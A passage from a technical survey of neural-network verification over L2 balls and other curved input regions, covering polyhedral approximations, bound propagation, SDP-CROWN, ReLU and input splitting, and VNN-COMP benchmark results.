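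The tests used 100 images per network, an L2 radius of 0.25 and a two-minute limit. The first four networks classify MNIST digits. The last classifies images of clothing and was trained to be easier to verify.

| Hidden layers | Fast projections: settled | Median time | GeoCert: settled | Mixed-integer program: settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 units | 95 | 0.012 s | 91 | 67 |
| 6 of 20 units | 88 | 0.174 s | 58 | 0 |
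| 9 of 20 units | 60 | 7.4 s | 20 | 0 |
| 3 of 40 units | 60 | 6.7 s | 27 | 0 |
| 20 of 100 units | 93 | 0.057 s | 50 | 0 |

The mixed-integer program failed on every image even with only 120 hidden units. On the same MNIST networks, ERAN, which combines bounds with a mixed-integer program, settled all 100 infinity-norm queries with a median time below 0.1 seconds. However, this comparison favors the box, whose half-width was 0.01. In 784 dimensions, the L2 ball's volume is more than 10^200 times larger, although Fromherz and colleagues describe the two regions as having roughly the same volume.

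These results date from 2019 and 2020, and hardware and optimisers have improved since. Bound propagation needs only the dual norm to handle a ball and is the more practical starting point for larger networks.

### Replacing the ball with a polytope

A user whose solver accepts only linear constraints can enclose the ball in a polytope and verify that instead. For the disc, eight inequalities are enough:

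−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and |x1| + |x2| ≤ 3/2

The region is an octagon, the intersection of the enclosing square with a slightly enlarged diamond. The function f is at most 4.5 on this octagon, so the query is verified without any squared terms.

The same construction works in n dimensions. The box with half-width r and the L1 ball of radius r√n both contain the L2 ball of radius r. The L1 ball does so because the absolute changes to n inputs sum to at most √n times the Euclidean length of the change. For 784 inputs, the box and the L1 ball each reach 28r from the centre. Their intersection reaches only √28 · r, or about 5.3r, since at most 28 inputs can change by the full r. This approximation uses 2n + 1 inequalities and n extra variables, and is much tighter than either shape alone but still loose.

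Even so, a verifier can prove a larger L2 ball with a loose linear region than with the exact quadratic one. Kim and Luedtke searched for the largest verifiable ball under the L1 and L2 norms, using the same binarized network and time limit. Dividing a verified L1 radius by 28 gives the radius of an L2 ball that lies inside the L1 ball and is therefore also verified.

| Program | L2 radius verified directly | L2 radius implied by the L1 result |
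|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 0.227 |
| With fixed units | 0.247 | 0.234 |
| With fixed units and pairs | 0.312 | 0.263 |

With the standard program, going through an L1 ball gives a radius more than four times as large as the direct route does. The direct route gives the larger radius only when the program includes the additional constraints.

A tight polytope needs far more faces. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2001), in *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, give a rough lower bound of e^(n/8) faces for n inputs, even if the polytope is allowed to reach twice as far from the centre as the ball. For 784 inputs, that is more than 10^42 faces.

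They then show that extra variables reduce this to a number proportional to n · ln(2/ε), where the polytope reaches at most 1 + ε times as far as the ball. The construction first pairs up the inputs. A new variable y1 must be at least √(x1² + x2²), another must be at least √(x3² + x4²), and so on. It then pairs the new variables in the same way until only one is left, which must be at most r. This turns the ball into a collection of two-dimensional conditions.

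Each of those conditions requires a point to lie in a disc, and the construction tests this by folding the plane. Taking absolute values moves the point into the upper right quarter. Rotating it by 45 degrees, then reflecting it upwards if it falls below the horizontal axis, leaves it within 45 degrees of that axis. The next fold, at 22.5 degrees, halves that range. Once the angle is small, the point's horizontal coordinate is almost equal to its distance from the centre, so a linear limit on that coordinate is nearly exact. Each fold takes only a few linear constraints and doubles the number of sides of the polygon that approximates the disc. Two folds give an octagon, and nine give 1,024 sides.

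For 1,024 inputs, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski count 5,784 extra variables and 13,566 constraints at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.000001 they count 10,899 and 23,758, so a thousandfold gain in accuracy less than doubles the size. They prove that no construction can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a network with a few hundred ReLU units, though, the description of the ball would be much larger than the description of the network.

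The rotations involve sines and cosines, most of which are irrational, and rounding them carelessly could cut off part of the ball. Kocuk replaces the angles with slightly larger ones from right triangles with whole-number sides. For example, the 46.4-degree angle in the triangle with sides 20, 21 and 29 can replace a 45-degree angle. The coefficients are then exact fractions, and the number of variables and constraints stays the same.

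### Which answers carry over

Suppose f must stay below 4. This fails on the disc, because f(0.7, 0.7) is 4.2 and the point (0.7, 0.7) lies in the disc, at a squared distance of 0.98 from the centre.

On the octagon, a solver might report the corner (1, 0.5), where f is 4.5. But the corner's squared distance from the centre is 1.25, so it lies outside the disc and is not a counterexample for it. The diamond with radius 1 lies inside the disc, and f never exceeds 3 there, so a solver would verify the diamond and miss the violation elsewhere in the disc.

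| Polytope | If the solver reports "verified" | If the solver reports a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the ball | The ball is verified | The user must check that the point is in the ball |
| Lies inside the ball | Only the polytope is verified | The counterexample is valid |

A user can turn an outer polytope into an inner one by shrinking it. *Polyhedral Approximation of Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets via Extended Formulations*, a computational study, derives an inner approximation from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's outer one. The octagon's corners are about 1.118 from the centre, so dividing all its coordinates by 1.125 places it inside the disc. The shrunken octagon's corner (8/9, 4/9) gives f = 4 exactly and is a valid counterexample.

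If neither polytope settles the query, the user can choose a smaller ε. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that some quadratic problems have no solution even though every approximation has one. This cannot happen with a ball and finitely many activation patterns, as long as the negated requirement uses ≥ or ≤. The nearest violation is then at some distance d from the center, and if d is greater than r, any outer polytope with 1 + ε below d/r contains no violation. In the running example, d/r is about 1.179, which is why an octagon was enough.

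## L2 balls in large networks

Bound propagation scales to larger networks than the exact methods, and the dual norm lets it handle a ball exactly at the input layer. This exactness is lost in the hidden layers, where a verifier replaces each ReLU with linear bounds. It builds these from separate lower and upper limits for each unit, in effect enclosing the layer's inputs in a box.

### The cost of a box around the hidden layer

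On the disc of radius 1, the dual norm limits both hidden inputs of the running network, x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2, to [−√5, √5]. The upper edge of each triangle is then y ≤ z/2 + √5/2, and adding the two gives

f(x) ≤ 1.5(x1 + x2) + √5

On the disc, x1 + x2 is at most √2, so the bound is 4.36 and the requirement f < 5 holds. If the verifier takes its limits from the enclosing square instead, they grow to [−3, 3] and the bound becomes 1.5√2 + 3, or 5.12. The verifier then can't prove f < 5, even though the last step still maximises over the disc.

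The exact limits also overestimate the maximum, which is 4.24. The first unit reaches √5 only in the direction (1, 2) and the second only in the direction (2, 1), but the box allows both to reach it at once. This has little effect with two units, but with n units the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Suppose a network feeds each of n inputs into its own ReLU and adds up the results, and the input region is the unit L2 ball. Every unit's limits are −1 and 1, so each upper edge is y ≤ x/2 + 1/2 and the constants add up to n/2. For 784 inputs, the constants total 392 and the linear part adds at most 14, so the bound is 406, while the true maximum is 28. Better limits cannot reduce this bound, because each unit's limits are already exact.

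### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation treats the units jointly. It introduces a new variable for each product of two existing ones and arranges these variables in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, a condition that always holds when the entries are the actual products.

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes both the network and the input region with quadratic constraints. For example, a ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y(y − z) ≤ 0, and an input x between l and u satisfies (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. A semidefinite program then searches for non-negative multipliers that make the weighted sum of the constraints rule out a violation.

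In this setting a ball is the easiest region to describe. A ball, like any ellipsoid, needs one multiplier, while a box needs one per input and a polytope needs one for each pair of its inequalities. The order is reversed in linear arithmetic, where a box is the easiest to describe and a ball is impossible to describe.

The drawback is that running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

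### SDP-CROWN and its one extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN takes a single linear bound from the semidefinite relaxation and puts it into ordinary bound propagation. Suppose a layer's inputs z lie in a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, and the verifier needs a lower bound of the form

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h

(For an upper bound on f, set every entry of c to −1.) Bound propagation supplies the slopes g. For any λ > 0, the following offset h is valid on the whole ball:

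h = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0)

Chiu and colleagues derive this from the dual of the semidefinite program, but the multiplier argument from the pentagon also works:

1. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the result.
2. The sum splits into a constant and a separate quadratic for each unit. For positive z_i, the linear coefficient is c_i − g_i − λẑ_i. For negative z_i, written in terms of |z_i|, it is g_i + λẑ_i.
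3. A quadratic at + λt²/2 with t ≥ 0 is never below −min(a, 0)²/(2λ). Adding up these minima and the constant gives h.

The verifier tunes λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. This bound adds one parameter, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has about n² for a layer of n units.

When the ball is centred at zero, the best λ has a closed formula and the offset becomes

h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

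If bound propagation uses the enclosing box instead of the L2 ball, with the same slopes, the offset contains the 1-norm instead of the 2-norm. The 1-norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its 2-norm, so using the ball shrinks the offset by at most a factor of √n. The offset shrinks by the full factor when all the entries have the same size, and not at all when only one is non-zero. In the example with 784 inputs, the entries all have the same size, so the offset shrinks from 392 to 14 and the bound becomes exact.

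This √n result covers a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For this case, Chiu and colleagues also prove that no better offset exists for the given slopes. The evidence for other centres and deeper networks is experimental.

To use the bound in a hidden layer, the verifier needs a ball that contains the layer's inputs. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so each layer multiplies the radius by at most its spectral norm. In the running network that norm is 3, so the hidden inputs lie in a circle of radius 3. The offset falls from √5 to 3/√2, and the bound on f is 3√2 (about 4.24), which is the exact maximum.

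### Results on networks trained to limit stretching

The product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. A verifier can use this constant with very little computation. For each wrong class, it takes the correct class's lead over that class at the original image and subtracts the radius times the Lipschitz constant of that lead. If every result is positive, the image is verified.

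Chiu and colleagues compared SDP-CROWN with this baseline and with three methods based on bound propagation. α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the linear bounds without splitting. β-CROWN, from *Beta-CROWN* (2021), adds splits on ReLU units. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), also reuses results from finished subproblems. For example, if the case with units A and B both on is verified, BICCOS adds a linear constraint that excludes this combination from the other subproblems.

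The main test used ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters and about 62,000 ReLU units. The table gives the share of the first 200 test images that the network classified correctly and the method verified. The last row gives the share that the network still classified correctly under attack by projected gradient descent, a standard search for adversarial inputs. No sound verifier can exceed that share.

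| Method | MNIST, 2 layers of 100, radius 1.0 | MNIST ConvLarge, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, radius 8/255 | Time per image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 0% | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 38% | 0% | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Lipschitz bound | 29% | 77% | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 79.5% | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | Too slow | Too slow | |
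| Upper limit from attacks | 54% | 84% | 72.5% | |

On the two large networks, up to five minutes of splitting per image verified almost no images, while multiplying a few matrix norms verified about half of the CIFAR-10 images and most of the MNIST ones. On the small network, however, both splitting methods beat SDP-CROWN. The full semidefinite relaxation came close to the upper limit on that network, but it took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

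An L2 ball of radius 8/255 is far smaller than the box of the same radius familiar from infinity-norm tests. It allows one colour value to change by eight brightness levels, or all 3,072 to change by about a seventh of a level each.

These networks also suit the method because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them with the spectral norm in the training loss, which keeps the balls small from layer to layer. On the large MNIST network, SDP-CROWN improved on the plain Lipschitz bound by only 2.5 points, so the training accounts for most of the result there. The training also lowers accuracy. The retrained MNIST networks classify between 79% and 89.5% of images correctly, while ordinary networks of similar size reach 98.5%.

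### Keeping the shape of a stretched ball

An ordinary network can stretch a ball much more in some directions than in others. The weight matrix in the running example turns the unit disc into a tilted ellipse that reaches 3 from the centre along (1, 1) but only 1 along (1, −1). SDP-CROWN can enclose such a set in a ball or in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Here both give the circle of radius 3, which is three times too wide in the narrow direction. In general, the enclosure can be too wide by a factor as large as the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest after scaling each axis, and this excess carries over to later layers.

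The circle does not loosen the bound on f, because f is largest along the ellipse's long axis, but it does loosen the bound on the difference of the two units, ReLU(x1 + 2x2) − ReLU(2x1 + x2). The true maximum of that difference on the disc is 3/√5, or about 1.34.

| Set that encloses the hidden inputs | Bound on the sum f | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Square with limits ±3 | 5.12 | 2.17 |
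| Square with limits ±√5 | 4.36 | 1.79 |
| Circle of radius 3 | 4.24 | 2.17 |
| Tilted ellipse (affine image) | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| None needed (exact maximum) | 4.24 | 1.34 |

A plain Lipschitz bound gives 4.24 in both columns, because it ignores the signs of the output weights.

The fourth row uses the affine-image method, which Chiu and colleagues developed later. It keeps the relation z = Wx + b between a layer's inputs z and the previous layer's outputs x, and encloses only x in an ellipsoid. This describes the first hidden layer's inputs exactly. In later layers, the only error in the shape comes from enclosing x.

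The price is a harder condition on the multipliers. Each unit now has its own λ_i, and the offset includes a number σ that must be at least the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M = Wᵀ diag(λ) W (when the ellipsoid is a unit ball). Enforcing this exactly would require a large semidefinite program at every step. The original SDP-CROWN in effect uses the square of the spectral norm times the largest λ_i, which is safe but crude. The new method instead computes

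σ = the largest value of M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (l_j/l_i)|M_ij| over all rows i

for positive scaling factors l, which it tunes along with the other parameters. This value is never below the largest eigenvalue.

For the difference of the two units, only the first needs a multiplier. With λ = (1, 0), the rows of M are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the largest eigenvalue is 5. The crude rule gives 9. The new rule gives 6 without scaling, and with l = (1, 2) both scaled row sums are exactly 5. Here 9 is the square of the circle's radius, and 5 is the square of the first unit's true limit, √5. In convolutional layers, most off-diagonal entries of M are zero, so the row sums take little computation and are often fairly tight.

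The second change concerns the slopes. SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN, which chooses them for a box. Consider the sum of two ReLU units whose inputs lie in a circle of radius 1 around (−0.5, −0.5). Each input ranges over [−1.5, 0.5], so the upper edge of each triangle has slope 1/4 and the box gives a bound of 0.85. Using the circle with the same slope lowers the bound to 0.73, and changing the slope to 0 lowers it to 0.5, which is exact. The new method optimises the slopes freely and can find the line with slope 0.

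Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. The products of the spectral norms in these networks range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.79 to 5.13 for the retrained networks. For a product of 1,132 and a radius of 0.15, the Lipschitz bound on the change in the output vector is about 170. Unsurprisingly, the Lipschitz baseline verified no images.

| Network | Radius | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting | Upper limit from attacks |
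|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
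| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The gain over the best earlier method on each network is 17 to 57.5 percentage points without splitting and 27 to 63.5 points with it. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, 11 to 14.5% of the images remain undecided, with neither a successful attack nor a proof. These networks have only two convolutional layers each, so the results are weak evidence about much deeper ones. The method also supports only ReLU networks so far.

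On the retrained CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the affine image raises the verified share from 63.5% to 66.5%, and splitting raises it to 70.5%, two percentage points below the upper limit. For the small MNIST network, the attacks in the affine-image tests gave an upper limit of 50.5%, but the full semidefinite relaxation had verified 53% in the SDP-CROWN tests. These figures conflict, so either the two set-ups differ slightly or some of the earlier proofs are wrong, perhaps through rounding.

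### Splitting on a ReLU unit

Fixing a first-layer ReLU as on or off cuts the ball with a plane, and a multiplier can account for this cut, as it did for the pentagon.

Suppose f must stay below 4.3 on the disc. The limits ±√5 give only 4.36, so the verifier splits on the first unit's input, z1 = x1 + 2x2. In the part where z1 ≥ 0, this unit is simply linear. The cut also restricts the second unit's input, z2 = 2x1 + x2, because for any β ≥ 0

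−z2 ≤ −z2 + βz1 = (β − 2)x1 + (2β − 1)x2 ≤ √((β − 2)² + (2β − 1)²)

With β = 0 this is the old limit of √5. With β = 0.8 it is √1.8, so z2 cannot fall below −1.34. The second unit's triangle becomes thinner and the bound on f drops to 4.296. In the part where z1 ≤ 0, f is at most 1.34. Both parts are below 4.3, and the query is verified. (SDP-CROWN's bound of 4.24 would have settled it without a split.)

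For a unit in a deeper layer, the verifier carries the term with β backwards through the linear bounds to the inputs and applies the dual norm there. *Beta-CROWN* gives the formula for every p-norm. The affine-image method uses the same splits and multipliers β. It computes its most computationally demanding term once, for the whole ball, and keeps the multipliers in that term fixed in all subproblems.

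*Beta-CROWN* also proves that splitting on ReLUs is complete, but its proof uses the linear program for an infinity-norm box. The same argument works for a ball, except that once every ReLU is fixed, the problem is to maximise a linear function over a ball cut by finitely many planes. This problem is convex and the ball is bounded, so optimising the multipliers brings the bound down to the exact maximum, or arbitrarily close to it. If a combination of ReLU states matches no input in the ball, the bound falls without limit and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

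Gradient steps only approach the best multipliers, so a subproblem whose maximum exactly equals the threshold may never be settled. Solving each fully split subproblem exactly as a quadratic program settles these cases and makes the procedure complete. The affine-image bound needs this final step regardless, because with its main multipliers fixed, it may remain inexact even after every ReLU is decided. For a network with 62,000 ReLU units, completeness is mostly theoretical, since there are far too many possible splits to check within any practical time limit.

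### Splitting on an input

Cutting a ball in half along one input leaves two pieces that are not balls, and the smallest ball that encloses each piece is as large as the original. For example, the straight edge of half a disc is the disc's full diameter, so the smallest circle around it has the same radius as the disc. In 784 dimensions, even cutting every input at the centre, which creates 2^784 pieces, would reduce the radius of the enclosing balls by less than 0.1%.

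The verifier should therefore keep the original ball and intersect it with the current box. The maximum of c·x over this intersection is easy to find. If the point that maximises c·x over the box lies in the ball, that point is the answer. Otherwise, each input takes the permitted value closest to x0_i + c_i/μ, and a search over the single number μ > 0 finds the point at distance r from x0. On the disc, for example, adding the limit x1 ≤ 0.3 lowers the maximum of 3x1 + 4x2 from 5 to about 4.72, at about (0.3, 0.954).

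The hidden layers need the same treatment. Chiu and colleagues extend their offset to an ellipsoid intersected with a box, which adds one multiplier per unit. After each cut, the verifier can compute new limits for the hidden units and use them in this formula.

As the pieces shrink, the bounds approach the network's true values, so splitting on inputs eventually verifies any requirement that holds with some margin. If the largest output on the ball only just meets the limit, the splitting may never end. The verifier can discard every box that lies entirely outside the ball, which it checks by adding up the squared distances from x0 to the box along each input. For a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, the ball fills only about 16% of its enclosing box, so the verifier discards many pieces early.

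## Curved regions written as a box followed by extra layers

Balls are unusual among curved regions because a closed formula gives the maximum of any linear function over them. No such formula exists for the set of slanted versions of a handwritten digit, or for the set of states from which a drone can regain its balance. VNN-LIB 1.0 also had no way to express these regions. Benchmark designers therefore add layers to the network that do the non-linear calculation, so the query needs only a box and linear conditions.

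### Two ways to move a curve into the network

The added layers can compute the network's inputs from a few parameters, with a box on the parameters as the region. The disc, for example, is the set of points

x1 = ρ cos θ, x2 = ρ sin θ, with 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1 and 0° ≤ θ ≤ 360°

This box maps onto the whole disc and nothing outside it, so the description is exact. But the network now begins with a sine, a cosine and two products.

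Mohapatra and colleagues generalized this idea in 2020 with Semantify-NN, which places layers that compute an image change, such as a rotation, in front of a classifier. An existing verifier can then treat the size of the change as an input.

The other way, which also worked for the pentagon, keeps the original inputs in an enclosing box and adds an output that measures whether a point belongs to the region. For an L2 ball, the extra output is s = (x1 − x0_1)² + … + (xn − x0_n)², and the query requires s ≤ r². For the running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) on the disc, the query consists of the four limits of the square and two conditions on the outputs:

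```
(assert (>= Y[0] 5.0))
(assert (<= Y[1] 1.0))
```

Here Y[0] is f and Y[1] is x1² + x2². Both lines are linear because the squares are in the network file.

An added output can also describe a region with gaps using only ReLU units. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 turns logical formulas into networks. Each variable must be 0 or 1, but the box also allows every value in between. A second output is positive whenever some input is not binary, and the query requires that output to be at most 0. For instance, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them. These queries use only linear arithmetic, and four tools solved all 100.

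### Squaring as a layer

A verifier that propagates bounds has to enclose the parabola x² between straight lines, much as it does with a ReLU. If x lies between l and u, then

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu and x² ≥ 2tx − t² for any t

The upper line is a chord and the lower one is the tangent at t. The largest gap between the chord and the parabola is (u − l)²/4, so halving the range cuts it to a quarter.

The choice of t can determine whether the ball has any effect. On the range [−1, 1], the tangent at the midpoint gives x² ≥ 0. The verifier then has only the bound s ≥ 0, so the condition s ≤ 1 excludes no part of the square. With t = 0.7 for both inputs, the tangents give s ≥ 1.4(x1 + x2) − 0.98. Combined with s ≤ 1, this implies x1 + x2 ≤ 1.415, which is almost the disc's true limit of √2. A verifier that chose the best tangents for every linear function would recover the dual-norm formula exactly.

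Cutting the box also helps. On the square, cutting each input's range at zero leaves only the upper right quarter undecided. The midpoint of each range there is t = 0.5, and the tangents give s ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5. So x1 + x2 is at most 1.5 wherever s ≤ 1, and f is at most 4.5, which verifies the query.

A tool that bounds f and s separately needs more cuts. It succeeds once the squares have sides of 1/8, because each square then has either f below 5 throughout or s above 1 throughout. Cutting this finely is impossible with 784 inputs, so for an image it is better to give the ball directly to a verifier that uses the dual norm.

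Non-linear layers also create more opportunities for wrong answers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Marabou passed queries about vision transformers, which multiply computed quantities together, to the optimiser Gurobi. Gurobi could report "infeasible", meaning that no violation exists, on queries where counterexamples were expected.

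### Images from a generator

Marabou's developers proposed the Dist Shift benchmark, which concerns sheared (slanted) images of handwritten digits. In its network, a trained generative model takes an image and a short code describing the shear and produces the slanted image, which a trained classifier then labels. The query fixes the original image and ranges over a ball of codes around that image's average shear, which another network computes. The benchmark has a version 1.0 file, so this ball is almost certainly a box.

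Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for the benchmark, which suggests 784 pixels plus a code of eight numbers. If so, a region with eight free dimensions describes a curved set of images in 784 dimensions. The guarantee covers the images the generator produces, which may differ from real slanted digits.

The network has fully connected layers with ReLU and sigmoid units. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and bound propagation encloses it between lines, as it does a parabola. Six tools solved all 72 queries, verifying 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, verified 53 of the 64, so the initial bounds were often tight enough.

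A query with few inputs can still be hard. The cGAN benchmark has only five: a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A generator turns these into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The query checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 queries, while CORA, NNV and n2v found counterexamples but verified none of the queries.

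### Rings around an equilibrium

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the system returns to the equilibrium, so engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a controller is stable. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies this method to a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a six-component state. Both the controller and V are learned.

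Each query concerns a ring of states, c1 < V(x) < c2, with randomly chosen limits. The ring has a hole around the equilibrium, so it isn't convex, and no simple formula describes it in terms of the six inputs. But if the network returns V(x) as an output, two linear conditions on that output describe the ring. A violation is a state in the ring where the stability condition fails, for example because V does not decrease in the next step.

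Computing the next step would normally require the drone's equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines. The benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the motion. According to its designers, ReLU is the only non-linear operation left. If that is literally true, V is piecewise linear and the rings have flat sides, so the whole query uses only linear arithmetic. A proof then applies to the approximate motion.

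α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, verifying 68 and finding 12 counterexamples, with less than half a minute allowed for each. No other tool verified a single one, although NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT eight. The network's size cannot explain this, since it has only 275 parameters.

The difficulty probably comes from combining the conditions. A tool that bounds each output separately can do this only on very small boxes. The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues helps because it can use a bound on V to remove parts of the box outside the ring. This is consistent with the large drop in subproblems they measured on the LSNC problems.

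### Power-flow constraints

Grid operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can predict the solution much faster than an optimiser can compute it, but the prediction may violate the physical constraints. The ml4acopf benchmark tests how large these violations can become when demand varies around a known load profile.

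The input region is an ordinary box, but the requirement is nonlinear. The power flowing along a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the designers added a second part to the network to calculate the violation of each constraint. The query then only compares each violation with a tolerance.

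The predicting part uses matrix multiplication and ReLU units. The added part contains sigmoid, quadratic, sine and cosine functions, so the verifier has to find linear bounds for all of these. The requirements are that power balances at each node and that line flows, generator outputs and voltages stay within their limits.

α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 queries and Vibecheck 66. NeuralSAT solved 48 and PyRAT 40, although both had solved all the Dist Shift queries. α,β-CROWN's developers had extended its branch and bound to general non-linear functions by 2024, which probably helped here.

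### Writing the condition in the query instead

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB makes some of these extra layers unnecessary, since a user can write a ball or an ellipsoid directly in the query. But its grammar has no sine, cosine or division, so ml4acopf still needs its added layers.

The new version also lets a query refer to values inside the network. Roy and colleagues describe a declaration that names the output of a hidden node so that assertions can constrain it. If a network already computes V on the way to its output, the user can limit V without changing the file. A user could also declare a generator and a classifier as separate networks and require each generator output to equal the matching classifier input. Both files would then stay as deployed, but the solver would have to detect that these equations only connect the two networks.

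One 2026 benchmark, on adaptive cruise control, has "non-linear" in its name and exists only in version 2.0, so its queries presumably contain the non-linear conditions themselves. Ladner and colleagues give no description of it. A related example appears in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), which may or may not be its origin. There a car must keep enough distance to brake:

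p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

where p is the distance to the car in front, v the relative speed and B the strongest braking. The boundary of this region is a parabola. A further condition, v² < 2ap, multiplies the distance by the acceleration a that the controller chooses, so it combines an input and an output of the network in one product.

Extra layers could also describe the braking region. Let w be the distance left over after an emergency stop, so that p = v²/(2B) + w. A box on v and w, followed by a layer that computes p, covers the region with one squaring operation and no additional condition.

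Five tools returned results on the benchmark's 50 queries:

| Tool | Verified | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 |

The 34 queries that α,β-CROWN verified and the 17 counterexamples that Vibecheck found add up to 51, so at least one query received both answers. No tool lost points for this, probably because of the competition's tolerance rule. A counterexample earns full points if the network's output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample does not count against a tool that verified the same query.

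### Replacing the curve with limits on each pixel

MetaRoom's queries concern a camera that moves slightly forwards or backwards, or turns slightly, in an indoor scene. One parameter, the distance or the angle, determines the whole image, so the possible images form a curve in a space of 5,376 colour values. MetaRoom's designers calculated these images from a detailed 3D scan of the room and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The query uses only the resulting box, with no extra layers to describe the curve.

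The verifier then only has to handle convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units. But the box also contains images that no camera position produces, because every pixel can vary independently within it.

Suppose the small network's inputs lie on the unit circle at an angle between 30° and 60°. Each input then ranges from 0.5 to 0.866, so the box around them includes the corner (0.866, 0.866), where f is 5.20. No angle produces this corner, but it violates the requirement f < 5, so the requirement can never be verified over the box, however finely the solver divides it.

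If the angle is the parameter, one cut at 45° is enough. Below 45°, x1 is at most 0.866 and x2 is at most 0.707, which limits f to 4.72. By symmetry, the same limit holds above 45°.

A user can make the same kind of cut before calculating the pixel limits, and MetaRoom's ranges are tiny. One range is a movement of 0.00001 metres in either direction, so covering a single centimetre would take 500 queries. Another is a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way, which would take 2,000 queries per degree.

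The pixel limits also have to hold for every camera position in the range. If a program only samples some positions, a pixel may exceed its recorded limits at a position between two samples, and the verifier cannot detect this.

### Choosing between the two

The table gives the number of queries that five tools solved in 2026.

| Benchmark | Non-linear operations in the network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV |
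|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | ReLU | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Dist Shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 57 |
| LSNC-ReLU | ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| ml4acopf | ReLU, sigmoid, squares, sine, cosine | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 19 |

The benchmarks differ in much more than their encoding, so the counts do not measure the effect of encoding alone. The counts do show that a user with a box and a ReLU network has many more tools to choose from. Bright, which supports only ReLU activations, solved 99 MetaRoom queries and did not enter the other three benchmarks.

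Extra layers work better when a few parameters control the region and vary over a wide range. The verifier can then split the parameters' ranges directly, and each split tightens the bounds on all the pixels at once. This advantage mostly disappears with hundreds of parameters.

Pixel limits are better when the range is so small that the box adds little, or when no verifier supports the operations that produce the images. MetaRoom arguably meets both conditions. Drawing an image from its scan requires finding the nearest scanned point for each pixel. The pixel's colour can jump when a different point becomes the nearest, and such jumps are hard to enclose between lines.

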